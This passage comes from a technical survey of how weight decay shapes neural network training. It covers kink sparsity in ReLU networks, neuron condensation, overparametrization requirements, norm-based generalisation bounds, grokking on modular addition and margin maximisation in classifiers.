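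As an example, the table compares three functions that fit the points (−2, 1), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). All three have slope −1 to the left of x = −1 and slope 1 to the right of x = 1.

| Shape between −1 and 1 | Cost with biases exempt | Cost with biases penalised | The same, with all inputs moved up by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, with kinks at −1 and 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 20.1007 |
| Parabola, (x² − 1)/2 | 2 | 2.30 | 20.1001 |
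| V shape, with one kink at 0 | 2 | 2 | 20.0998 |

All three functions have the same penalty if the biases are exempt, but the V shape is the unique minimum if the biases are penalised. It predicts −1 at x = 0, which is correct if the true function is |x| − 1 but not if it is flat in the middle. This preference for the V shape depends on where the data lie and almost disappears when the inputs are far from zero.

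Boursier and Flammarion prove that the interpolating function with the smallest parameter norm is always unique when decay covers the biases. It also has the fewest possible kinks, provided that no stretch curving in one direction contains six or more consecutive data points. Data from a smooth curve such as a parabola can violate this condition. In their experiment with 200 units and a regularisation factor of 10⁻³, the network trained with penalised biases ended with two kinks, the minimum for its data. The network with unpenalised biases had scattered kinks and was almost smooth in places. When the initial weights were small, both networks reached sparse solutions, which Boursier and Flammarion attribute to the implicit bias of training. They say the benefit of sparsity for generalisation remains unclear.

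### Ten points and three ReLUs

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir tracked the whole training trajectory in a small example. They trained a student network with 100 hidden units on ten values of a teacher function, a sum of three ReLUs, at random inputs between −2 and 2. They initialised all the student's weights and biases independently from a Gaussian with variance 4, and applied weight decay with λ = 10⁻³ to all of them.

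These initial weights are large. At the start, the total change of slope is about 255 on average, and about 70 of the 100 kinks fall between −2 and 2. By t = 1 the training loss was close to zero, but the network predicted poorly between the ten training points. Its function was close to the one that unpenalised flow would have found. The weight norm began to fall at around t = 1/λ = 1,000. By t ≈ 100,000 the network still fitted the points, but its norm was much lower, its function had only a few kinks, and its test loss had dropped substantially.

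The final function resembles those favoured by the penalty that includes biases. However, its norm, though much lower, may not be the lowest possible, and the teacher, which has three kinks, suits the penalty's preference. The two-phase theorem does not cover the run either, because it assumes a smooth loss.

### How the kinks come together

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, study how decay reduces the number of distinct kinks after a fit from large initial weights. For one input and penalised biases, write the input weight and bias of a unit as a length r and an angle u, so that w = r cos u and b = r sin u. The position of the kink depends only on the angle. Let eᵢ be the prediction minus the target for example i, and define

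q(u) = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ max(0, xᵢ cos u + sin u)

This measures how the remaining errors correlate with the output of a unit at angle u. With half the average squared error as the loss, a balanced unit with a positive output weight has a size A = vr that follows

dA/dt = −2(λ + q(u))A

and its angle moves towards lower values of q, at the rate du/dt = −q′(u). The unit shrinks where q is above −λ and grows where q is below −λ. It can therefore come to rest with a non-zero size only at an angle where q equals −λ and has zero slope. For negative output weights the signs reverse.

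Decay keeps the errors from vanishing, so q never becomes zero everywhere. As the weights and the kernel shrink, the errors grow, so the dips in q deepen and attract nearby units more strongly. With n examples, q has at most 4n peaks and dips, which forces the many units into a few angles.

In the main experiment, a 200-unit network was trained on four examples of a function made of two ReLUs. The training loss reached its minimum at epoch 447. The sizes of the units settled by about epoch 16,000, while their angles were still spread out. By epoch 80,000 the angles had formed tight groups, and the network's function was close to the target.

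The theorem about this grouping assumes that the units are exactly balanced, that they no longer switch on or off for any training example, and that the dips move slowly. Xu, Lin and colleagues do not prove that the groups form at the target's kinks, and with other targets they found more groups than the target needed.

### Infinitely many units

The function q can also be used to test whether a network has the lowest penalised loss. At a global minimum, |q| is at most λ at every angle, including those where the network has no units. If q were below −λ at some angle, adding a small positive unit there would lower the penalised loss. The flow can still stop at a worse solution if no existing unit can grow at that angle.

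Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, remove this obstacle by letting the number of units go to infinity. They describe the network as a distribution of units over all possible weights. The loss is convex in this distribution, though not in the weights. If the initial distribution covers every direction, some units can always grow where that would help. They prove that if the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum, with or without a suitable penalty.

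The theorem requires a differentiable model, so it does not apply to ordinary ReLU networks. Chizat and Bach fix the sign of each unit's output and make each input weight a signed square, z|z|, of a trained parameter z. Decay on z then penalises the absolute values of the input weights. With one input, the penalty for a kink at x is its change of slope times 1 + |x|, whereas an ordinary ReLU network with weight decay has the factor √(1 + x²), so the global minimum can be a different function.

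The proof does not establish how many units are enough or how long training takes. In a demonstration with ordinary ReLU units, a four-unit teacher and no penalty, training failed with 5 units but succeeded with 10 and 100.

### How many units decay requires

Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, give a count for finite networks. They divide the parameter space into regions within which every unit is active on a fixed set of training examples and has an output weight of fixed sign. With n examples and d inputs, suppose that the number of units is at least of order

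min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ) · ln(n/ε)

Then all but a fraction ε of the regions contain a global minimum of the penalised loss and no local minima that are not global.

The proof resembles a coupon-collector argument. Some optimal network has at most n + 1 active units, and a region contains a global minimum if the activation patterns of its units include those of all the active units in that network. If enough patterns are chosen at random, they almost certainly include the ones needed.

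A bias counts as an extra input, so the ten-point experiment has d = 2. Only 40 patterns are then possible, and 100 units cover most of them. With 100 examples and ten inputs, there are about 8 trillion patterns. Earlier work found that, without decay, on the order of n/d units are enough to make regions with spurious minima rare. Training with decay requires more units because very few of the many interpolating solutions have the smallest norm.

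The requirement is sharp for some data. If the training inputs are mutually perpendicular, each unit keeps its initial activation pattern throughout training. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues prove that, if λ is not too large, the flow fails to reach the global minimum with probability at least 1 − m/2^k, where k is the number of positive targets or the number of negative targets, whichever is larger. With 1,000 units, 20 positive targets and 20 negative targets, this probability is above 99.9 per cent, whatever the scale of the initial weights.

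Perpendicular inputs are close to a worst case. For random inputs labelled by a teacher network, few regions contained a global minimum below the threshold, but at most about a tenth contained a spurious local minimum. From regions with neither, the flow can cross into other regions. The theorem also counts regions regardless of their size. How far above the minimum the norm ends up in networks of realistic width is still an open question, though Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues expect the excess to be small.

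### Small initial weights

Even with a favourable landscape, gradient flow from small initial weights can fail to reach the lowest-norm network that fits the data. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues prove this for a family of datasets with d examples in d ≥ 3 dimensions, where a single ReLU unit, the teacher, generates the targets. The inputs lie close to directions chosen so that a network with units in several directions can fit the data with a smaller norm than the teacher.

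While the weights are tiny, every unit either turns towards one common direction or becomes inactive, outputting zero on every example. The active units then grow together and fit the data as if they were one unit. Decay shrinks the inactive units to zero, and they never reactivate to lower the norm. The result holds for any width of at least two, with a probability that approaches one as the width grows, provided the initial weights and λ are small enough.

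This is consistent with the infinite-width theorem. Chizat and Bach fix the initial distribution before letting the width go to infinity. Here, the required initial scale depends on the random directions of the units, so it may have to shrink as the number of units grows.

In experiments with 100 units, the scale of the initial weights affected the final norm. The decay was equivalent to λ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ with plain squared error, and every run fitted the data to an error of about 10⁻⁸. Runs from small initial weights ended with a squared norm near 2, the value for the teacher alone, while runs from large initial weights ended with a markedly lower norm and with units in three directions, as in the global minimum. This supports the claim that large initial weights help the flow reach the lowest norm, but no theorem yet proves it.

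In this example, reaching the lowest norm is not an advantage. The higher-norm solution is almost exactly the teacher, whereas the lower-norm solution matches the teacher on the training data but is wrong on some other inputs.

### What a small norm guarantees

Norm-based generalisation bounds limit the gap between training and test loss for every network whose norm is below some value. Parhi and Nowak prove one for classifiers with two output classes. Let B be an upper limit on Σ|vⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖ and C be twice the length of the longest input. For a loss that lies between 0 and C₀ and has slope at most 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

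test loss ≤ training loss + 2BC/√n + C₀√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

The middle term comes from the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks within the limit can match random labels. The bound does not include the number of units, so it can hold for a network with far more weights than examples.

The bound tightens as weight decay lowers the norm. For inputs between −2 and 2, the middle term falls to 0.1 at 57,600 examples when B = 3, but only at 416 million when B = 255, the average at the start of the ten-point run. The bound explains little about learning from ten points, because the middle term is then 7.6 even when B = 3.

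The problem is worse in larger networks. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes purely norm-based bounds as "largely vacuous by large margins", meaning that they exceed the largest possible error. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) attributes this partly to most such bounds depending on the product of the layers' norms, although it notes an informative bound for two-layer networks based on a different method. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) cites evidence that norm-based bounds are sometimes smaller for networks that generalise worse. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* adds that these bounds require the norms of the trained weights, which theory cannot yet predict.

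Other bounds replace the norm with the distance from the initial weights, which is often much smaller after ordinary training. Existing bounds of this kind are often vacuous too, and *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) works towards a non-vacuous one for two-layer networks. Such bounds suit a network that stays near its initial weights, but the slow drift moves it away from them. In the ten-point run, the initial weight vector has a length of about 35. As decay removes most of that length, the distance from the initial weights grows towards 35, so a distance-based bound gets worse while the test error improves.

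## Modular addition and delayed generalisation

Addition modulo p gives the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. Networks that train on this task with weight decay usually fit their training examples early and generalise much later, a delay called grokking. The slow drift caused by weight decay explains the length of this delay in most experiments, but it can't explain grokking in networks trained without weight decay.

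### The task and its circular solution

Each number enters the network as a one-hot vector, which has p entries, all zero except a single 1. The network has one output for each of the p possible answers, and the largest output determines its answer. All one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so the inputs don't show that 5 comes after 4. Power and colleagues first saw grokking on tasks of this kind. They trained networks on some of the possible questions and held out the rest, and the networks generalised to the held-out questions thousands of steps after fitting the training ones.

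A network can fit the training questions by memorising them, which is no help with the rest. It can also place the numbers on a circle, with a at the angle 2πka/p for some whole number k, called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) is highest when c is the right answer. A single frequency leaves little room for error. For p = 97 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. Averaging over all p frequencies separates them completely:

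(1/p) Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) = 1 if c is the right answer, and 0 otherwise

Trained networks use some of these frequencies. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed the inner workings of a transformer that had grokked and found this kind of trigonometric algorithm, which had formed gradually while test accuracy was still flat. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in one-layer transformers with p = 97. Before generalisation, 10 to 16 per cent of the energy in the network's outputs lay outside the frequencies of the final solution, compared with less than 0.4 per cent afterwards. Most of the energy was therefore in the right frequencies while the network still failed on held-out questions.

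### An always-optimal second layer

The two-phase theorem describes the drift after the fit but not the features that it produces. Musat derives an explicit equation for the first layer of a two-layer network by assuming that the second layer is always optimal for it. Let X hold the training inputs, Y the targets and W₁ the first-layer weights, and let H = φ(XW₁) be the hidden activations, where φ is the activation function. With H fixed, finding the best second layer is ridge regression. As λ goes to zero, its solution becomes

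W₂ = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y

provided that the rows of H are linearly independent. This fits the training data exactly, so only the penalty remains, and the cost of a first layer is

R(W₁) = (λ/2) [‖W₁‖² + tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y)]

where tr is the trace. The trace term equals ‖W₂‖². It is large when training examples with different answers have similar activations, because the second layer then needs large weights to tell them apart. Weight decay therefore favours a first layer that is small and also makes the answers easy to read off. With A = (HHᵀ)⁻¹ and time measured as τ = λt, the first layer follows

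dW₁/dτ = Xᵀ[(AYYᵀAH) ⊙ φ′(XW₁)] − W₁

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry.

Musat tested this by simulating the equation directly rather than training a network. The simulation used 512 ReLU units, p = 37 and 70 per cent of the 703 unordered pairs. This gave 492 training examples, so the hidden layer was only just wide enough for an exact fit. In five runs, test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and reached 100 per cent after about 2,000 steps of size 0.001, or τ ≈ 2. In the run that Musat analysed in detail, the first-layer weights eventually formed circles of equal size in perpendicular planes, and different frequencies depended on different hidden units.

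Since the training loss was exactly zero throughout, a better fit to the training data cannot explain the improvement. The simulation is good evidence that lowering the norm among zero-loss solutions is enough to produce circular features.

The approximation is less reliable for predicting how long this takes. In the product model, with output xy and target 1, the optimal second weight is y = 1/x and the approximation gives dx/dτ = 1/x³ − x. At (2, 0.5) this is −1.88, close to the −1.76 of the true projected flow. At (0.5, 2) it is 7.5, seventeen times the true value of 0.44, because a small change in x requires a large change in y, which takes time under gradient flow. The approximation would be accurate if the second layer learned much faster than the first, but ordinary training gives both layers the same step size.

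### Measured delays

In linear models, the number of steps is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). Kim tested whether this law also holds for a network that learns modular addition. The network had 128 hidden units with a quadratic activation. Kim trained it on 158 of the 289 pairs for p = 17, using squared error and full-batch gradient descent with momentum and coupled decay. The initial weights were five times their usual size, which made the network memorise first. With η = 0.2, λ = 0.0003 and β = 0.9, training accuracy reached 100 per cent after about 400 steps, and test accuracy reached 90 per cent after about 10,500.

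Kim then tried 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that reached 90 per cent test accuracy in time, a log-log plot of the step count against (1 − β)/(ηλ) had a slope of 1.01, where exact proportionality would give 1. All the runs shared one data split and one set of initial weights, so the experiment did not measure variation between seeds.

The linear theory's law for the delay held for this network, but the rest of the theory fits less well. Late in training, the excess test loss fell at a rate of 0.00045 per step, against a predicted 0.0006. Kim also identified the directions that changed held-out predictions but not training predictions at step 2,000, and held these directions fixed. The weights' component in them shrank several times more slowly than the theory predicts. The relevant directions must therefore have turned substantially during training, which is a sign of feature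 learning and violates the assumption used to derive the law.

Truong and colleagues varied λ in their transformers, which trained on half of all pairs with AdamW. They used η = 0.001 and ten seeds for each λ. The table gives the average number of steps to 99 per cent test accuracy, and the delay since the network reached 99 per cent on its training data. (The delays follow from a rescaled figure in the paper.)

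| λ | Runs that generalised | Steps to generalise | Delay after fitting | Squared norm at fit | Squared norm later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,200 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,100 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 990 | 2,648 | 266 |
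| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | – | 599 | 602 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – | 232 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the total number of steps sixfold and the delay about twelvefold. The drop in the delay is closer to the tenfold drop that a 1/λ law predicts. The total falls less because fitting the training data takes more than half of the steps at λ = 1.

The runs at the two ends of the table failed for different reasons. Those with λ of 0.01 or less stopped after 15,000 steps, but if the delay grows as 1/λ, a run with λ = 0.01 would need about 120,000. These runs therefore do not show that grokking requires a minimum strength of decay. At λ = 5, decay was apparently too strong for the network to fit its training data.

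Truong and colleagues propose that the delay is proportional to

(1/γ) ln(‖θ_fit‖² / ‖θ_gen‖²)

where θ_fit and θ_gen are the weights at the fit and after generalisation, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks. They measured γ = 0.0014 per step at λ = 1. Because this exceeds ηλ = 0.001, they conclude that AdamW amplifies the decay. But if each weight shrinks by a fraction ηλ per step, its square shrinks by about 2ηλ, or 0.002. The measured rate is slower than free decay, as one would expect if the loss holds part of the weights in place.

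Across seven values of p from 53 to 127, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured delays, which fell from 2,086 steps to 585. However, the number of training examples also rose nearly sixfold over this range, and more data could shorten the delay for other reasons.

Their step-size results fit the gradient-flow account poorly. Under gradient flow, halving the step size should double the number of steps. At λ = 1, they reduced η twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, and the average time to generalise rose from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of 119. They take this as support for a 1/η law because a straight line fits the averages fairly well, but the product of η and the step count rises sixfold. AdamW rescales every gradient, so its steps can stay large even when the gradient is small. The resulting jitter may help the network generalise when η is large, though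 nobody has tested this here.

Truong and colleagues also repeated the experiment with stochastic gradient descent at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The weights shrank almost to zero and the network never fitted its data. They conclude that grokking needs an optimiser such as AdamW, with which the network can memorise its data despite strong decay. A simpler explanation is that λ = 1 is too strong for gradient descent. In the product model, too, the weights collapse to zero at any λ of 1 or more. Kim's network grokked under gradient descent with a λ about 3,000 times smaller.

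Pracher and colleagues also used full-batch gradient descent, with coupled decay and no momentum. They trained 7,560 two-layer ReLU networks and 1,890 small transformers on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of η and λ. Among the networks that grokked, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ) for both architectures.

Expressing the time to generalise as accumulated decay, λt, makes these studies comparable. Each step adds ηλ, or ηλ/(1 − β) with momentum and coupled decay.

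| Study | Model | Optimiser | Test accuracy reached | λt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musat | Two-layer ReLU, p = 37 | None (simulated flow) | 100% | 2 |
| Kim | Two-layer quadratic, p = 17 | Gradient descent with momentum | 90% | 6.3 |
| Truong and colleagues, λ = 0.1 | Transformer, p = 97 | AdamW | 99% | 1.3 |
| Truong and colleagues, λ = 1 | Transformer, p = 97 | AdamW | 99% | 2.1 |
| Pracher and colleagues, one run | Two-layer ReLU, p = 23 | Gradient descent | 90% | 2.3 |
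| Pracher and colleagues, median | Transformer, p = 23 | Gradient descent | 80% | 0.9 |

The individual training runs in this table differ by factors of more than 2,000 in both η and λ, but they all generalise at a λt between about 1 and 6, except for the AdamW runs with very small steps, where λt is as high as 10. Kim's value is the highest in the 1 to 6 range partly because the initial weights were five times larger than usual, and shrinking them by a factor of five takes a λt of 1.6. Except in those AdamW runs, the slow drift gives the right order of magnitude for the delay, but the timing alone is not evidence of feature learning.

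### How decay could strengthen features

In Pracher and colleagues' theory, the error that weight decay leaves after the fit can strengthen the neural tangent kernel. For modular addition, they reduce this process to two quantities for a single frequency. One is the kernel's strength γ along that frequency, and the other is the remaining error e, which is negative while the output is too small. For a two-layer homogeneous network and half the summed squared error, these approximately follow

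de/dt = −(γ + 2λ)e − 2λy

dγ/dt = −ae − 2λγ

where y is the size of the target along that frequency and a measures how strongly the error changes the kernel. The error settles quickly, at −2λy/(γ + 2λ). Putting this into the equation for γ gives

dγ/dt = 2λ [ay/(γ + 2λ) − γ]

Decay weakens the kernel directly, but it also sustains the error that strengthens it. Both effects are proportional to λ when λ is small, so the kernel changes over a time of order 1/λ. Its strength settles at

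γ* = −λ + √(λ² + ay)

y is zero along any pattern that the task doesn't contain, and the kernel decays to zero there. In the product model, a is close to 4 and y is 1, so γ* is close to 2, the value the exact equations give.

Suppose the network answers each held-out question correctly once γ passes that question's threshold. If the thresholds lie close together, test accuracy jumps even though γ grows smoothly. Kim's theory predicts a smooth decline in test loss and does not explain this jump. The equation for γ* also implies an upper limit on useful weight decay, because a large λ keeps γ* below the thresholds. Even stronger decay prevents the network from fitting its training data.

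In the grids of trained networks, those with weak decay memorised their training examples but did not generalise within the available steps. Those with moderate decay grokked, and those with strong decay either stopped fitting the training examples or never fitted them.

The numerical agreement is less convincing, because the theoretical boundary between memorising and grokking depends on four numbers that Pracher and colleagues fitted to the observed boundary. With the fitted values, the kernel's strength would grow by only 0.03 per cent between fitting the training data and generalising, and every predicted time would need to be multiplied by 25. They acknowledge that the fitted values do not determine how much the kernel grows. Where decay is weak, a plain 1/λ curve describes the boundary about as well. The grids therefore support the 1/(ηλ) time scale much more than they support the claim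 that features grow.

The kernel provides better evidence. In a network with 256 hidden units and p = 97, Pracher and colleagues averaged the kernel over all examples with the same answer. A periodic pattern in the resulting 97-by-97 matrix kept sharpening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already flat for much of that time.

They also trained 40 pairs of networks, with the same data and initial weights within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its averaged kernel towards that of an already trained network. On average, the networks with the penalty reached 50 per cent test accuracy after about 13,500 steps, and the others after 20,200. Better early features therefore brought generalisation forward. But the trained network's kernel already contained the circular order of the answers, so the penalty supplied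 information about the task. The experiment doesn't show that the error left by weight decay builds such features in ordinary training.

The theory also needs a to be positive, which Pracher and colleagues infer only from the pattern that they observed in the kernel.

### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection to explaining grokking through weight decay is that networks can grok without it. In 2023, Gromov described a two-layer network that groks modular arithmetic under plain gradient descent with squared error and no regularisation. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues attributed grokking to a late move from the kernel regime to feature learning. They could produce or remove grokking by changing how close to the kernel regime a network started, and their examples included polynomial regression without weight decay. In 2025, Prieto and colleagues found that without weight decay, a classifier's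 scores can grow until rounding errors in the softmax wipe out the gradient and stop learning. Once they prevented these errors, networks grokked without weight decay.

Gromov's and Kumar's examples seem to conflict with Boursier and colleagues' tentative claim that grokking in regression needs weight decay, but they don't contradict the two-phase theorem. Without decay, gradient flow stops once the training loss is exactly zero, so any delayed improvement in test error has to happen while the loss is small but still falling. This can take a long time. In linear regression with λ = 0, a coordinate with eigenvalue h = 0.001 takes about 700 time units to move halfway to its fitted value. Meanwhile, it contributes little to the training loss but can contribute a lot to the test loss if new inputs vary more in that direction. A classifier can also classify every training example correctly well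 before its squared error reaches zero, which makes the delay look longer when it is measured by accuracy.

Proponents of weight-decay theories mostly reply by limiting their claims. Kim lists grokking without weight decay among the things the theory does not explain. Pracher and colleagues accept that several mechanisms can coexist, and that the slowly changing quantity behind the delay depends on the loss and the optimiser. They also cite work by Notsawo and colleagues in which other penalties, such as those favouring sparse or low-rank solutions, produce similar delays.

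Weight decay is therefore sufficient for grokking but not necessary. Where it is present, the 1/λ law is good evidence that it sets the delay. But if a network can also generalise without decay, the law should break down at small λ, where the delay should level off at its value for λ = 0. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari saw this in their narrow network. For modular addition, Truong and colleagues' runs at small λ were too short to show whether the delay levels off.

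### Lower norm and lower test error

The theorems about slow drift show that the weight norm falls. Whether the test error falls too is a separate question, and Wang and colleagues study it for a broad class of deep networks with smooth activations. They divide the input space into cells, each containing one training input. Let x be a new input with true target g(x), and let xᵢ be the training input in the same cell, with target yᵢ. Then

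E‖f(x) − g(x)‖² ≤ 3E‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖² + 3E‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖² + 3E‖yᵢ − g(x)‖²

where E is the average over new inputs. The right-hand side adds up the variation of the network's predictions within cells, the error on the training data, and the data error, which is the mismatch between each training target and the true targets in its cell. Training cannot change the data error. In this picture, grokking occurs when the training error becomes small long before the variation does.

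Wang and colleagues bound the variation by a sum over layers and prove that, under gradient descent with weight decay, this sum shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − 2ηλ per step, apart from three remainders. One remainder measures how far the layers are from being homogeneous, another is proportional to the penalised loss, and the last is proportional to ‖∇L‖/λ. From this they derive two conditions for the variation in a layer to fall to a given fraction of its current value:

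- **Sufficient.** The remainders are small enough compared with the current variation, and training stays near the zero-loss solutions for long enough, which means a number of steps of order 1/(ηλ) times a logarithm.
- **Necessary.** The current variation exceeds a threshold proportional to the departure from homogeneity. The threshold rises with depth, which may help explain why later layers often take longer to settle.

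Wang and colleagues explain that their bound cannot guarantee an improvement unless the necessary condition holds, but a network that violates the condition may still generalise. The sufficient condition is harder to meet than it looks. During the slow drift, the loss gradient has to cancel the part of the decay that points away from the solution manifold, so the gradient's size is proportional to λ. Dividing the gradient by λ therefore leaves a remainder that stays about the same however weak the decay is.

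Even if the variation does fall, the test error may not, because the data error can be large. Modular addition is an extreme case. Suppose that each held-out pair belongs to the cell of the nearest training pair. With one-hot inputs, the nearest pairs are those that share one of the two numbers, and pairs that share exactly one number always have different answers. The squared distance between two different one-hot targets is 2, so if half of all pairs are held out, the data error alone contributes 3 to the bound. A network that outputs zero for everything has an error of only 1. (Strictly, the theorem needs inputs with a continuous distribution, but adding a little noise to the one-hot vectors would hardly change these numbers.)

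Grouping pairs with the same answer into one cell would remove the data error, but choosing such cells requires knowing the rule. The variation would then measure whether the network gives 3 + 5 and 1 + 7 the same answer, which is what it has to learn. The bound does not explain why weight decay would help the network learn this.

A lower norm helps with modular addition because, on this task, the circular solution needs smaller weights than memorisation does. The simulation at zero training loss supports this, and so does Truong and colleagues' finding that the squared norm fell by a factor of 7 to 10 or more in runs that reliably generalised. In a 2024 analysis cited by Pracher and colleagues, Mohamadi and colleagues found that the early kernel solution can need many examples to learn modular addition, while feature-learning networks of bounded norm generalise from fewer.

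Other tasks may not share this property. Truong and colleagues also trained small networks to compute sparse parity, where the answer is whether an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. All 15 runs reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on both training and test data, with no delay between the two. The networks' squared norms were 1.6 to 2 times larger at the end of training than when they first fitted the data.

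## Classifiers that separate their training data

If a network can classify all its training examples correctly, the logistic loss has no minimum at finite weights. With weight decay, training ends at finite weights. As the decay strength λ goes to zero, the direction of the weights that minimise the penalised loss approaches the direction that separates the classes by the widest gap.

### Why the weights never stop growing

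With labels yᵢ of 1 or −1, the logistic loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢf(θ; xᵢ)))

The margin of example i is yᵢf(θ; xᵢ), which is positive if the network classifies the example correctly. The margin of the training set is the smallest of its examples' margins. The data are separable if some parameters θ make the training set's margin positive.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the loss of a linear classifier has no finite minimum when the data are separable. Let u be any weight vector that separates the data. At every θ, the inner product of u with the loss gradient is a sum of negative terms, one for each example, so the gradient is never zero. Without weight decay, the weights therefore grow without bound. This violates the two-phase theorem's assumption of a bounded flow, and Boursier and colleagues say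 the solution manifold lies "at infinity".

The loss e^(−w) with a single weight shows how decay changes this. For large w it is almost the same as the logistic loss. Without decay, the flow from w = 0 is w = ln(1 + t), which reaches 4.6 at t = 100 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. With decay,

dw/dt = e^(−w) − λw

and growth stops where we^w = 1/λ. For λ = 0.01 this is at w ≈ 3.39. It moves out to 7.23 for λ = 10⁻⁴ and 15.7 for λ = 10⁻⁸, so squaring λ only slightly more than doubles the final weight.

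Fitting and drifting are also harder to tell apart here than in regression. Close to the endpoint, the curvature of the loss is only λw, so w settles at the rate λ(1 + w). For λ = 0.01, this is 4.4 times the rate at which an unconstrained weight decays, compared with 101 times in linear regression with h = 1 and the same λ.

### The orthogonal component

As in linear regression, weight decay shrinks the component of a linear classifier's weights orthogonal to the training inputs as e^(−λt). Without decay, this component keeps its starting value, while the component in the span of the inputs grows like ln t. The orthogonal component therefore has less and less effect on the direction of the weights, which alone determines the predicted class.

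Suppose the only training input is (1, 0), with label 1, and the weights start at (0, 1). The table shows the gradient flow for the exponential loss.

| Time t | w₁, no decay | w₂/w₁, no decay | w₁, λ = 0.01 | w₂/w₁, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.42 | 2.30 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 0.22 | 3.37 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.14 | 3.39 | 0.00001 |

If a new input (1, −20) also has label 1, the classifier gets it right once w₂/w₁ falls below 0.05. This happens at t ≈ 180 with decay and at t ≈ 485 million without it. A classifier can therefore generalise late without weight decay, but this may take too long to observe.

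### The maximum-margin direction

A linear classifier's normalised margin is its margin divided by the length of its weights, which equals the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. The maximum-margin direction maximises this distance. It is also the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so it is the counterpart of the minimum-norm solution in regression.

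Soudry and colleagues prove that unpenalised gradient descent with small enough steps converges to this direction from any starting point. For almost every separable dataset, the weights after t steps are ŵ ln t plus a bounded remainder, where ŵ is the shortest vector. Each example's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−margin), so the examples with the smallest margins dominate as the weights grow. The error in the direction falls only as 1/ln t, while the training loss falls as 1/t.

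Rosset, Zhu and Hastie prove in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that, as λ goes to zero, the penalised minimiser tends to the same maximum-margin direction. The minimiser's norm grows as λ falls. If two directions have normalised margins m₁ > m₂, then at norm r the first has a loss smaller by a factor of about e^((m₁ − m₂)r). For large enough r, this factor outweighs any difference in how many examples lie close to the boundary, so the direction with the larger margin has the lower loss. The proof requires the loss to vanish quickly enough, which the logistic loss does but losses with polynomial tails do not.

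For linear classifiers, training for ever without decay gives weights with the same direction as training for ever with decay and then letting λ go to zero. In regression, the two limits differ by the orthogonal component of the starting weights. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) extends the classification result to all convex, strictly decreasing losses, if either path has a limiting direction.

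The λ → 0 limit is a poor approximation at moderate values of λ. For the training inputs (1, 2) and (1, −1), both with label 1, the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). With the exponential loss, the penalised minimiser is 3.5 degrees away from this direction at λ = 10⁻², 1.7 degrees at 10⁻⁴ and 0.8 degrees at 10⁻⁸. Halving the angle requires roughly squaring λ.

A penalty on the sum of absolute weights selects a different direction, the one that maximises the margin relative to that sum. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) prove this in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, a paper on building a classifier from many simple ones. Weight decay on a diagonal linear network amounts to such a penalty on the network's coefficients, so the penalised minimiser tends to this sparser kind of classifier.

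### Global minimisers and stationary points

For networks that are homogeneous of degree k, the normalised margin is the margin divided by ‖θ‖^k. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, extend the result of Rosset and colleagues to these networks at any depth and width. As λ goes to zero, the normalised margin of the global minimiser of the penalised loss tends to the largest that the architecture allows. If γ is the normalised margin, the penalised loss is roughly

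e^(−γ‖θ‖^k) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

and at any given norm, a larger γ makes it smaller.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study the flow without decay. With the exponential loss summed over the examples, they define a smoothed margin, ln(1/L)/‖θ‖^k, which approaches the normalised margin as the weights grow. They prove that the smoothed margin never falls once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly. To do so, they split the motion of the weights into changes in length and changes in direction, and show that any change in direction raises the smoothed margin. The norm grows as (ln t)^(1/k), and every limiting direction is a stationary point of the problem of minimising the norm subject to all margins being at least 1. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) builds on this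 result for a favourable family of multiclass datasets.

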